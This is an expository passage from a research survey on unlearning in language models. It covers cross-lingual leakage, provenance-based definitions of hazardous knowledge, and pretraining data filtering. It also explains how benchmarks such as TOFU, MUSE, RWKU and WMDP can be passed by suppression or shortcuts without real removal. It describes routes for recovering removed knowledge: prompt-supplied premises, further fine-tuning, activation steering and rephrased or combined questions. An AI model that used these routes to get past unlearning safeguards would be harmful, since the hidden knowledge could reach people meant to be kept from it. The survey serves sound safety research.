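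They measure how much of the original knowledge remains with this ratio:

- remaining access = (U − R) / (T − R)

T, U and R are the probabilities of the correct answer in the trained, unlearned and reference models. If they are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the remaining access is 0.2/0.8, or 25%, and unlearning has removed 75%.

Skow and colleagues stopped each method once it had removed at least 95% of the knowledge in the language used for unlearning, then tested the other languages. One of the three methods, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

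| Method | Removed in the same language | Removed when only the question changes language | Removed when question and answer change language | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

(A figure above 100% means that the correct answer became less probable than in the reference model.)

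When a fact was unlearned in one combination of question and answer language, removal was equally complete in fewer than 20% of the other combinations. Those other combinations also had much less to remove. Training in one language had raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.82 in that language, but by only 0.09 when the question and answer were both in another language. So the models hadn't fully learned the translations as the same fact either.

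Even changing only the script of a question can make a difference. In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned an invented author's genre using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the correct answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The two versions contain the same words in the same order, so any sensible test of sameness, other than an exact text match, would treat them as identical.

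Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, looked more closely at what the languages share. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, trained models in one language, and had them unlearn two of the 200 authors in the same language or a different one. They marked the responses with a version of the mutual-implication test, in which a smaller model judged whether the response and the correct answer implied each other. Native speakers checked 50 of its verdicts in each language.

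A Qwen model trained in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about those authors. Unlearning in English lowered this score by 90 points, but unlearning in German lowered it by only 17, and in Chinese by 7. The effect between two languages also depended on which one the model had learned the facts in. Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish-trained model's score in Turkish by 55 points, but unlearning in Turkish lowered the English-trained model's score by only 16.

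The Turkish-trained model scored only 11 on English questions, yet unlearning in English destroyed more than half of its ability to answer in Turkish. Xiang and colleagues think the model connects questions in both languages to the same internal information but has difficulty expressing the answer in a language it wasn't trained in. A second experiment supports this. The English-trained model scored 11 on German questions, but its score rose by 61 points when they told it to answer in English.

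They also compared the models' internal activity before and after unlearning. The early and middle layers still represented the different languages in much the same way, and most of the change was in the later layers, which produce the words. Altering this activity in the unlearned models restored about half of the lost knowledge on Qwen and 90% on Gemma. These figures are closer to upper limits than to typical results, because the researchers chose the strength of the alteration using the forgotten questions themselves. Information that was gone from the weights could not have come back this way, which means much of the removal must have been suppression.

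Other studies found the same general pattern. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that, in three model families, forgetting often spread between closely related languages but could weaken considerably across languages and scripts. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), removing a stereotype in English didn't always remove it in Hindi. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) suggests that forgetting may not fully carry over because the weights a model uses for the same fact in different languages only partly overlap.

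A language model seems to have some shared information about a fact that it can reach through many wordings. The evidence doesn't support treating the fact as a single item, like a row in a table, or as a separate item for each sentence. Current methods often block some wordings without removing the shared information. A provenance-based definition should therefore list facts by meaning, with translations and reversed relations under one entry. Tests have to cover many wordings of each entry, including other languages, because checking only English questions doesn't show whether the fact is gone.

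Unlearning in every language at once isn't a good remedy. Skow and colleagues found that it did more damage to retained facts and to the models' ability to write in several languages. Their alternative, COVER, selects a few languages for unlearning by measuring how similarly the model represents translations of harmless text. In tests on TOFU with three of six languages selected, COVER left 7.8% to 27.3% less access in the other three than the average choice of three did. But in a separate test across all six languages, about a quarter of the models' responses still revealed the target in full.

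A requester may also want translations to count as different facts. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) distinguishes requests that apply to every language from requests that apply to only one. For example, a publisher that owns only the German rights to a novel might want a model to stop reproducing the German text, but have no claim over the English version. Current methods are poor at limiting removal to one language. When NPO removed material in Arabic only, the score for facts that the model should have kept was 0.596 in Arabic but averaged 0.030 in the other languages.

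## Whether hazardous knowledge can be written as facts and rules

Researchers have tested deep unlearning mainly on invented families and novels, where someone can write down the relevant facts and often the rules. Many developers care more about hazardous knowledge, but nobody seems to have published a proposal to specify it using the database theory of provenance.

A few papers come close to the idea, and anyone judging it has to piece the arguments together from them. Wu and colleagues cite the database theory but apply their definition to family relationships. Zhao and colleagues cite the original paper on provenance semirings and the best-known benchmark of hazardous knowledge, but their MemoRepair only traces items that an agent derived from its own records. Kim and colleagues define their target as a list of items of knowledge, with no rules connecting them. Xue traces training records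 to their authors and calls connecting that kind of provenance with the removal of knowledge an open challenge.

### When one specialist fact is enough

Let H be a piece of hazardous knowledge that no document states directly. Facts a and b appear only in a few specialist papers, while c, d, e and f are general science that undergraduates learn. An expert declares one rule, that a, c and d together imply H.

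H then has the polynomial acd, so removing any one of the three facts breaks its only derivation. The developer protects c and d because they are general facts that students and doctors need. The only minimal cut left is {a}, so she can remove that one obscure fact and keep the rest of science.

Some hazardous knowledge may be possible to write as facts and rules. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, doubt most claims about unlearning but accept that some training data is dangerous enough in itself to remove, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect that scientific and engineering knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. They contrast it with tendencies such as toxicity, which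 a model can display without any particular knowledge.

A written list of rules would also let people dispute specific rules and choices. A chemist could point out that a rule lacks a premise, and a regulator could ask why the developer protected d. That is much harder with a trained classifier, which scores each document without giving a reason that anyone can check.

At present, outsiders often can't see even that much. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered the training data of a model with public weights for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that AI companies reveal very little about such work, partly for competitive reasons.

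### Skills and matters of degree

Triples suit facts such as "Ruth is Daniel's parent", but much practical knowledge has a different form. A cook could write down a soufflé's ingredients, oven temperature and order of steps. A model that had forgotten all of these might still help someone whose soufflé had collapsed, by asking sensible questions about the oven and the egg whites. It is hard to say which triple the developer should have removed to prevent that.

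Some of a cook's knowledge is also tacit, meaning that she can use it but can't explain it. For example, she can feel when to stop folding in the egg whites. A list of facts would miss this, but the omission may matter less than it seems, because if nobody can put a skill into words, a language model probably didn't learn much of it from text.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their work. They measure factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but causing harm may require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools.

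Hazard is also a matter of degree, whereas a fact either follows from others or doesn't. A since-rescinded US executive order referred to "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to weapons. It is unclear whether a model that shortens a novice's work by a tenth holds the hazardous knowledge. Attaching a number to each rule might help, but the developer would then need a way to add up many small contributions, which is an open problem for databases.

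Anthropic's experience suggests that harm is hard to define even in ordinary language. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution" describing which content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was harmful, then asked a large language model to flag documents that violated it. This was the best of their classifiers on artificial test documents, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed documents and false alarms. A smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

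On real training data, the ranking of the two filters reversed. Filtering with the smaller model alone reduced the resulting language model's knowledge of weapons. When Chen and colleagues added the constitution-based classifier as a second step, the language model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. They suggest that harm may be too nuanced to define with simple instructions, though the artificial documents may also have represented real ones poorly. A constitution is much vaguer than a set of logical rules, so this is only indirect evidence about such rules.

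### What the user already knows

Deep unlearning considers only the facts that the model retains. Bogen and colleagues point out that the ability to make something dangerous also depends on what the user knows, and that a model could supply a "missing piece" that is harmless by itself.

The definition can accommodate this. As before, K is the set of facts the model held, U the facts removed from it and R the rules. If W is what the user already knows, the requirement becomes:

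- H is not in Ω((K∖U) ∪ W, R)

The right cut now depends on the user. In the example with the single rule:

| What the user already knows | What the model must lack |
|---|---|
| c and d | a |
| a | c or d |
| a and d | c |
| a, c and d | No removal helps |

The cut {a} works against a science student who already knows c and d. It fails against someone who has found the specialist paper but doesn't understand the background, because the model can still teach her c and d. To stop every user who lacks just one of the three facts, the developer would have to remove all three, even though c and d are in ordinary textbooks.

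Whoever writes the rules would have to choose a reference user and decide how much that person already knows. Companies already do something similar. An earlier version of OpenAI's safety framework, which Bogen and colleagues quote, asked whether a model would help an expert develop a new threat or help someone with basic training in a relevant field create a known kind of threat. Rules could make such a choice explicit, but someone would still have to make it.

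### Premises shared with ordinary science

Protecting general science works only if every derivation of H uses at least one specialist fact. Bogen and colleagues, however, say that a school chemistry course contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and that removing all of school chemistry to prevent this would probably go too far. In the lettered example, this would be a rule that c, d and e imply H. No cut would then exist, because all three facts are protected.

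The problem affected *WMDP*, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security stand in for hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) also describes an unlearning method meant to remove "an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples". The developers applied it to biology and cyber security but not to chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

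A defender of the provenance approach could reply that finding out that no cut exists is useful, because the developer would know in advance that removal can't work for this target and could rely on other safeguards. That is reasonable if the rules are right, but it doesn't help with the removal itself.

### A specification too dangerous to publish

A public list of rules would be easier to audit, but it would also help the people it was meant to stop. They would learn what is worth looking for from the targets and which harmless-looking facts to combine from the derivations. Even reporting a cut would help them, because an attacker who reads that removing fact a is enough learns to look for a.

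Researchers already have a mild version of this problem. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they had filtered out, although they worked only with a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. A blog post about the project, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, explains that they could be "relatively transparent" about their data and results because the knowledge was not unsafe in itself, a reason that would not apply to a developer working on real hazards.

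The material that defines what a model should forget can also help restore that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from a collection of 24,453 scientific papers, which its owners share only with registered users. They used the same collection to test whether further training could teach the filtered models the missing subject. They note that making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and suggest that assembling good data may be a major obstacle for an attacker. Leaked material of this kind would leave an attacker with less data to assemble.

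Keeping the specification secret would help, and a regulator or a few vetted scientists could still inspect it. The developer could also publish how she chose the targets and who checked the rules. But the vetted scientists may not include the chemist who would have noticed a missing rule, and a missing rule can make the calculated cut useless. Looking for missing rules is also risky, because it means searching for new ways to cause harm.

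A secret list can also leak through the model's behaviour. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning* that when a model refuses to explain how to make a certain chemical, a malicious user may infer that the chemical is worth pursuing.

### Putting removed knowledge back through the prompt

*UnUnlearning*, a short paper from Google DeepMind, mainly argues that a user can reintroduce removed knowledge by describing it in the prompt. This is possible because language models can learn a new task or concept from a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning.

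Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with animals. They call the basic properties axioms and the concepts built from them theorems:

- Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat.
- A cat that is big and striped is a tiger.
- Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, and it still knows what a cat is. A user can write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. If M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and X the removed material, they describe the result as:

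- M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

A model that had never encountered tigers in training could do the same, so even exact unlearning wouldn't prevent it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They admit that these filters have limits too, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

In this example, the developer removed a definition, which works like a rule. Users can easily supply it themselves, as they can with the definition of a grandparent. Deep unlearning would instead require removing one of the properties from which "tiger" follows, and that would make the model worse at zebras or cats.

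The argument is weaker when the missing piece is a specialist fact. A user who doesn't know the fact can't put it in the prompt, so removing it from the model still protects against her unless she can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues add that if she can find the information with a search tool, the model may add little, because she could use that tool without it. But Bogen and colleagues point out that the model could still explain a document she had found and didn't understand. *UnUnlearning* contains no experiments on how often each situation occurs.

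Bogen and colleagues distinguish more generally between removing data and suppressing outputs. Retraining without certain documents can't delete "latent" information, the patterns a model infers from many documents. Suppression can target such information but doesn't guarantee it will never appear. Neither method controls what people do with an innocent answer. For instance, a model that suggests new drugs can't establish by itself that a molecule is safe for people, because that requires laboratory work and trials.

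They therefore want policymakers to stop expecting a model that can do "everything but X" and to ask instead whether a developer made reasonable efforts. This is sensible advice about guarantees, but experiments would have to measure how much protection an imperfect removal provides.

### Models that never learned the topic

A model trained on data with a topic filtered out is the closest thing to a model that never learned that topic. O'Brien and colleagues trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens.

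O'Brien and colleagues' filter had two stages. A program searched each document for about 6,000 terms that another language model had extracted from the collection of papers. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, which decided whether to exclude it. The strictest version skipped the classifier and excluded every document that the first stage caught, 8.42% of those in the main part of training and 9.36% of those in a shorter final part. The two-stage version excluded only 4.96% of the documents in the final part. Filtering accounted for less than 1% of the computation used in training.

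The filtered models did about as well as guessing on a version of the WMDP biology questions that hid the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues found no decline in unrelated abilities. When trained further on text about the missing subject, the models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training.

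O'Brien and colleagues don't present this as a permanent barrier. They say that 300 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms, and someone able to run a short training session could probably run a longer one. Their models were also weaker than other public models of similar size.

Filtering didn't help when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When each question came with the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful material, made the models much less able to use the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and information in the prompt.

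This confirms part of Shumailov and colleagues' argument, but the test was easy by design. Each answer was supposed to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract, so a model could succeed by finding the answer in the text. A harder test would supply one premise and require the model to combine it with facts it had kept.

Chen and colleagues measured a much smaller effect at Anthropic. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's small advantage over guessing. It caused no significant drop on the harmless tests at that setting. When they made the filter stricter, the main side effect was worse performance on ordinary chemistry and biology.

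The most detailed follow-up is Rathi and Radford (2026), *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a history article could lose a medical phrase and keep everything else. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did.

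Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. A developer using unfiltered data could have matched its predictions of medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and those of a model trained with document filtering with about 1/30.

Labelling errors reduced these gains considerably. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and deliberately adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text compensated for a poor classifier but did more harm to performance on other subjects. The filtered models could recognise medical text in general but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, which would make it hard to apply different policies to different parts of a subject.

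Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with one fixed set of capabilities. The company says it has shown that a developer can confine knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses to a removable part of a model's weights. Vetted biologists could then use the complete model while everyone else gets a reduced one. This would suit a definition that depends on the user, although someone would still have to specify what belongs in the removable part.

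### What filtering means for each definition

Under the retraining view, a filtered model is itself the reference. If the forget set is exactly the documents the filter excluded, the model succeeds by definition, even if it answers every question when given an abstract. The broader definition of Triantafillou and colleagues is harder to satisfy, because the filter must have found every example of the unwanted knowledge. The experiments suggest that such a reference can be useful, since the filtered models resisted further training much better than models researchers modified afterwards.

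Filtering looks less effective when judged by a model's outputs, because a filtered model that repeats hazardous information from a document in its prompt has still disclosed it. A guarantee about outputs therefore has to specify whether it covers prompts that contain the information. Circuit breaking helps prevent this kind of disclosure, but by itself it resists further training much less well than filtering does, so a developer may need both.

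The poor scores without abstracts are encouraging for deep unlearning. They suggest that models of this size couldn't reconstruct much of the missing specialist knowledge from the general science that remained, as one would expect if most derivations of the targets depended on documents that the filter had removed.

But the filters removed text by subject, without calculating which facts implied a target. They excluded over 8% of all documents rather than one fact such as a, so the results don't show that a small cut exists. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A developer may be able to keep a model ignorant of a whole subject without knowing which few facts it would have been enough to remove.

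Choosing text by subject can also miss important premises. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text improves an ability without containing the relevant knowledge, and that their classifier could overlook it. Their example is GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

### Cuts for more capable models

A model that reasons better can derive more from the same facts. In the lettered example, suppose that losing a or b costs 1 and losing any of the general facts costs 100. The table adds one inference at a time and ignores repeated uses of a fact:

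| What the model can infer | Polynomial for H | Cheapest cut | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H from a, c and d | acd | {a} | 1 |
| Also H from b, c and e | acd + bce | {a, b} | 2 |
| Also a from c, e and f | acd + bce + cdef | {c} | 100 |

In the last row, the model can work out the specialist fact a from general science, so deleting a alone no longer achieves anything. The smallest cut again contains only one fact, but that fact is part of every undergraduate course. If the developer protects c, d, e and f, no cut is left.

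The smallest loss a developer must accept to block every derivation of the target knowledge can never fall as a model gains inferences. Every old derivation still works, so any set of deletions that blocks all the derivations after the gain would also have blocked all those before it. The number of facts in the set with the smallest loss can rise or fall, so it is a poor measure of that loss.

A list of rules also goes out of date as reasoning improves. For example, c, e and f may always have implied a without any person or model noticing. An expert who wrote the list without that rule would have made no mistake that a reviewer could have found at the time, but her cut would fail once a model could make the inference.

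So far, experiments haven't shown this effect. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. They warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses or from material a search tool supplies. O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but says it "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". Because the tested models were so small, O'Brien's prediction seems more likely than the trend continuing indefinitely.

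Search tools add another difficulty, because they give a model access to facts that aren't in its weights. If the model can look up a fact whenever it needs to, removing that fact from the weights changes little. The developer would have to restrict the searches or check the results.

Rathi and Radford still expect filtering to be useful for advanced models. A model that lacks a fact has to look it up or reason its way to it, and the extra text it writes gives a monitoring system more chances to detect what the user is trying to do.

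## What current benchmarks measure and where they fail

Researchers usually judge a removal with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for grading the answers. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year. Of these, 82% used separate sets of questions about the material to forget and the material to keep. The TOFU and WMDP benchmarks alone accounted for 31% of the papers. TOFU, WMDP, MUSE and RWKU define the target differently, and none of them systematically tests whether a removed fact still follows from what the model retains.

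### TOFU and the retrained model

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. A developer trains a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Training a second model without the chosen authors also takes little compute, so developers can compare the result with a model that never saw them.

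The main score starts from a "truth ratio" for each question about a forgotten author:

- truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of a paraphrased correct answer

If a model gives the wrong answers an average length-adjusted probability of 0.1 and the correct answer 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. If it gives them similar probabilities, the ratio is close to 1. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase of the correct answer because training inflates the probability of the original wording.

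A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the retraining reference by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For example, if 70% of one model's ratios are below 0.5 but only 40% of the other's are, the gap is at least 0.3. The test's p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the final score, called forget quality, and a high value counts as good forgetting.

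This is a fair test of the retraining view, but it is weak on the smallest task. With only two authors and 40 questions, the gap has to reach about 0.3 before the p-value falls below the usual 0.05 threshold. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of about 0.1 is enough. A high forget quality for two authors may therefore only mean there were too few questions to detect a difference.

TOFU also combines nine scores on material the model should retain into a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have a harmonic mean of 0.31, compared with an ordinary average of 0.81.

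In January 2024, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried on TOFU's two-author task reached a forget quality of 0.05. By June, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) had reported 0.99. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) still called TOFU the "de facto testbed" almost two years after its release. But Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers omit the retrained model and only check whether the correct answer has disappeared. Used this way, the benchmark tests outputs instead of the retraining view.

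### MUSE and RWKU

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It lists three things that the owner of the text might want. The model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or show any sign of having trained on it. The developer wants to preserve other knowledge and to handle both large removal requests and successive ones.

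To look for signs of training, they try to distinguish the forgotten articles from similar ones that the model never saw. The measure of success, AUC, is about 0.5 when the attempt does no better than guessing. They compare it with the AUC for a retrained model:

- privacy leakage = (AUC after unlearning − AUC after retraining) ÷ AUC after retraining

A large negative value means the model still assigns the forgotten articles unusually high probability. A large positive value means it assigns them unusually low probability, which also reveals that someone tried to remove them.

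The table shows results on the news articles for a model with 7 billion parameters. The first three columns of scores measure overlap with the correct text, out of 100.

| Model | Reproducing forgotten articles | Answering questions about them | Answering questions about other articles | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8% |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0% |
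| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4% |
| NPO, held close to the original model on other articles | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8% |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | −99.8% |

The first two columns test the output view, and lower scores are better. Gradient ascent and NPO have perfect scores there, but only because the models can no longer answer anything. The retrained model scores 20.8 and 33.1 because some of the text is predictable and some answers are easy to guess. Privacy leakage tests the retraining view. Quoting one MUSE column without the others can easily mislead readers.

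Lee and colleagues also found that performance on the other articles generally fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and as they made four removal requests in succession.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is closer to how an ordinary person would ask for a removal. It covers 200 famous people and provides the developer with only a name and a short description of each, with no documents to forget or keep. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues had the model itself write about each person and used that text as the forget set.

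RWKU tests removal with 13,131 questions, including fill-in-the-blank, ordinary and adversarial ones. Another 11,379 questions cover neighbouring facts that the model should keep. A model that has to forget Stephen King should no longer be able to say who wrote *The Shining*, but should still be able to say who plays Jack Torrance in the film. RWKU has no retrained model for comparison, so it tests the output view, with a wider range of questions than most benchmarks.

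### WMDP as a proxy for hazardous knowledge

The first version of WMDP contained 4,157 questions, each with four possible answers. Its developers started by describing how an attacker might use a language model in biology, chemistry or cyber security. Academics and consultants then wrote questions about what such an attacker might need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information.

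The questions therefore leave out the most dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* distinguishes general science, which a model should keep, from knowledge that would be directly useful for a weapon. The questions cover a level in between, which relates to the most dangerous knowledge in one of three ways:

- Precursors are earlier work that more dangerous work builds on.
- Neighbours are topics close to the boundary of what is sensitive.
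- Components are individual parts of something that requires several.

The developers argue that removing this middle level will also remove much of what lies beyond it. For components, this is an informal claim about derivations, and it holds only if every derivation uses at least one removed component. For neighbours, there may be no derivation, only an expectation that a method that removes one topic will affect the other. The developers report that models with lower scores were also less capable of malicious use, which gives the proxy some support. But they don't list which facts imply which, so nobody can use the score to check that the removal is complete.

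A model with a low score on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. After unlearning, a low score is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, because unlearning may have suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

A successful method lowers accuracy on WMDP without lowering it much on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Guessing gives 25% on both. The original results for RMU, which Thaker and colleagues reproduce, were as follows:

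| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP cyber security | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |

On WMDP biology, RMU removed 84% of the model's lead over guessing, while the average across all MMLU subjects fell by only one point.

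These figures date from 2024 and come from a 7-billion-parameter model, so they show little about the strongest models of 2026. They also left later methods very little room to improve, because 31.2% is already close to the 25% expected from guessing. By 2025, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were already close to guessing on a version of the biology questions without answer choices. A low WMDP score is therefore no longer a good way to tell strong methods from weak ones. In 2026, Yoon and colleagues still discuss WMDP among the leading benchmarks, but classify it as a measure of suppressed capability because it doesn't define any training data to delete.

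### Refusals, nonsense and shortcuts

Several methods have scored very well without removing anything. Thaker and colleagues showed how easy this can be with a filter for TOFU that searches each question and response for the full name of an author the model is meant to forget, and replaces the response with an apology if it finds one. The filter blocked every question about these authors on the two smaller tasks and 99.7% on the largest, where it missed one pair that gave only a surname. It never blocked a question about anyone else.

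This filter would not score well on Maini and colleagues' metric, because a fixed apology doesn't resemble the retrained model's responses. But it would score very well in the later papers that only count missing answers.

A similar shortcut affected WMDP. A method called ECO uses a classifier to recognise forbidden questions and disrupts them before they reach the model. In an early version, the classifier relied on a line that the testing software adds to each question to name its subject. The word "college" often appeared in this line for harmless questions but not for WMDP questions. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time.

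On RWKU, the best overall forgetting result for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters came from a prompt instructing the model to behave as if it had forgotten the target person. Its score on ordinary questions fell from 76.4 to 1.9, although its weights did not change. The same instruction had much less effect on Phi-3, a smaller model, whose score fell only from 47.4 to 34.6.

The Llama result is misleading when a developer presents it as evidence that the information is gone. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods in AI agents, similarly criticizes methods that do change the weights for treating a model's answers to a set of questions as sufficient evidence of what it still knows.

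### Changed and combined questions

Changing the form of a question often brings back an answer that seemed gone. Jin and colleagues trained a Llama model to say it did not know the answers to questions about a person. Its score on ordinary questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had apparently learned to refuse questions, but not to withhold the answers when filling in a blank.

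Thaker and colleagues cite a similar result for the Who's Harry Potter model. Researchers had used sentence completion to train the model to forget the books, but it could still answer multiple-choice questions about them. The experiments on paraphrases and translations described earlier suggest the same conclusion.

Unlearning methods can also fail when questions are combined. Thaker and colleagues put two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about an author to keep. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to refuse declined to answer either. ECO answered both correctly, revealing information about the forgotten author. Gradient ascent looks weaker on separate questions but was the most stable method on paired ones.

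One test of WMDP replaced a wrong answer in harmless MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. The correct answer remained, and the original model generally did slightly better because one of the alternatives had become easier to reject. After RMU, however, accuracy across all subjects fell by 28 percentage points, to little better than guessing. A more robust version of RMU did worse than guessing in every category tested.

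So a model with an almost unchanged MMLU score could fail an ordinary biology question because of one irrelevant word. This also casts doubt on the low WMDP scores, because a model that RMU has disrupted may fail a question even if it still holds the answer.

### Facts that still follow from others

*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, by Wei, Niu and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to include derivations in a benchmark of real facts. They picked 200 facts that a Llama model could recall and 200 that a Qwen model could recall, from a public collection based largely on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked each model about chains of up to three facts that might link the target fact's subject to its object. They then gave every fact the model still affirmed, with its level of confidence, to a second language model, which rated from 0 to 5 how surely the target followed from those facts alone.

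Effectiveness is the average fall in this rating relative to its starting point:

- effectiveness = average of (rating before − rating after) ÷ rating before

If the rating falls from 5 to 2, the effectiveness for that target is 0.6. Wei and colleagues also calculated the score for the target alone, as an ordinary benchmark would.

In most of their experiments, effectiveness was at least 20% lower when the judge could see the supporting facts, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. Some of these percentages are less dramatic than they sound. One method's effectiveness on Llama fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007, so it had barely removed anything in the first place. The experiments in which unlearning did have a substantial effect are more informative:

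| Model and method | Effectiveness, target only | Effectiveness, with supporting facts | Answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent plus training on other facts | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8% |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.796 | 0.622 | 26.2% |
| Qwen, SCRUB | 0.963 | 0.941 | 60.7% |

SCRUB trains a model to differ from its original version on the forget set and match it elsewhere. The gap nearly disappeared for SCRUB on Qwen, where unlearning had also changed about 40% of the answers about neighbouring facts. This fits the earlier finding with DUMIC that a badly damaged model can look thoroughly unlearned because it has lost the supporting facts too.

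In one case, a model became uncertain whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto, but it retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred from these two facts that the firm had created the building. They don't imply it, since an architect could be known for one of a company's buildings and have nothing to do with another, but they are a good enough clue for a guess.

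The judge can also make mistakes. Wei and colleagues compared its ratings of 50 targets with those of three doctoral students and found a strong correlation. Where the ratings differed, the students had often overlooked a connection among 50 to 100 facts, and the judge had sometimes missed a multi-step inference.

### Knowledge that comes back

A model may fail every question about a fact and still store that fact in its weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a definition of removal that excludes such cases. Suppose a model has to forget that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. After complete removal, the weights should be the same as if the true year had been 1949, apart from the usual randomness of training, so nobody could work out the year from them.

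Researchers tested whether removed facts were still in a model's weights by dividing the facts into two groups that were as unrelated as possible. They trained the unlearned model further on one group and measured its accuracy on the other. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help a model guess the year of an unrelated one, so any correct answers it recovers about the second group must have been in the weights already.

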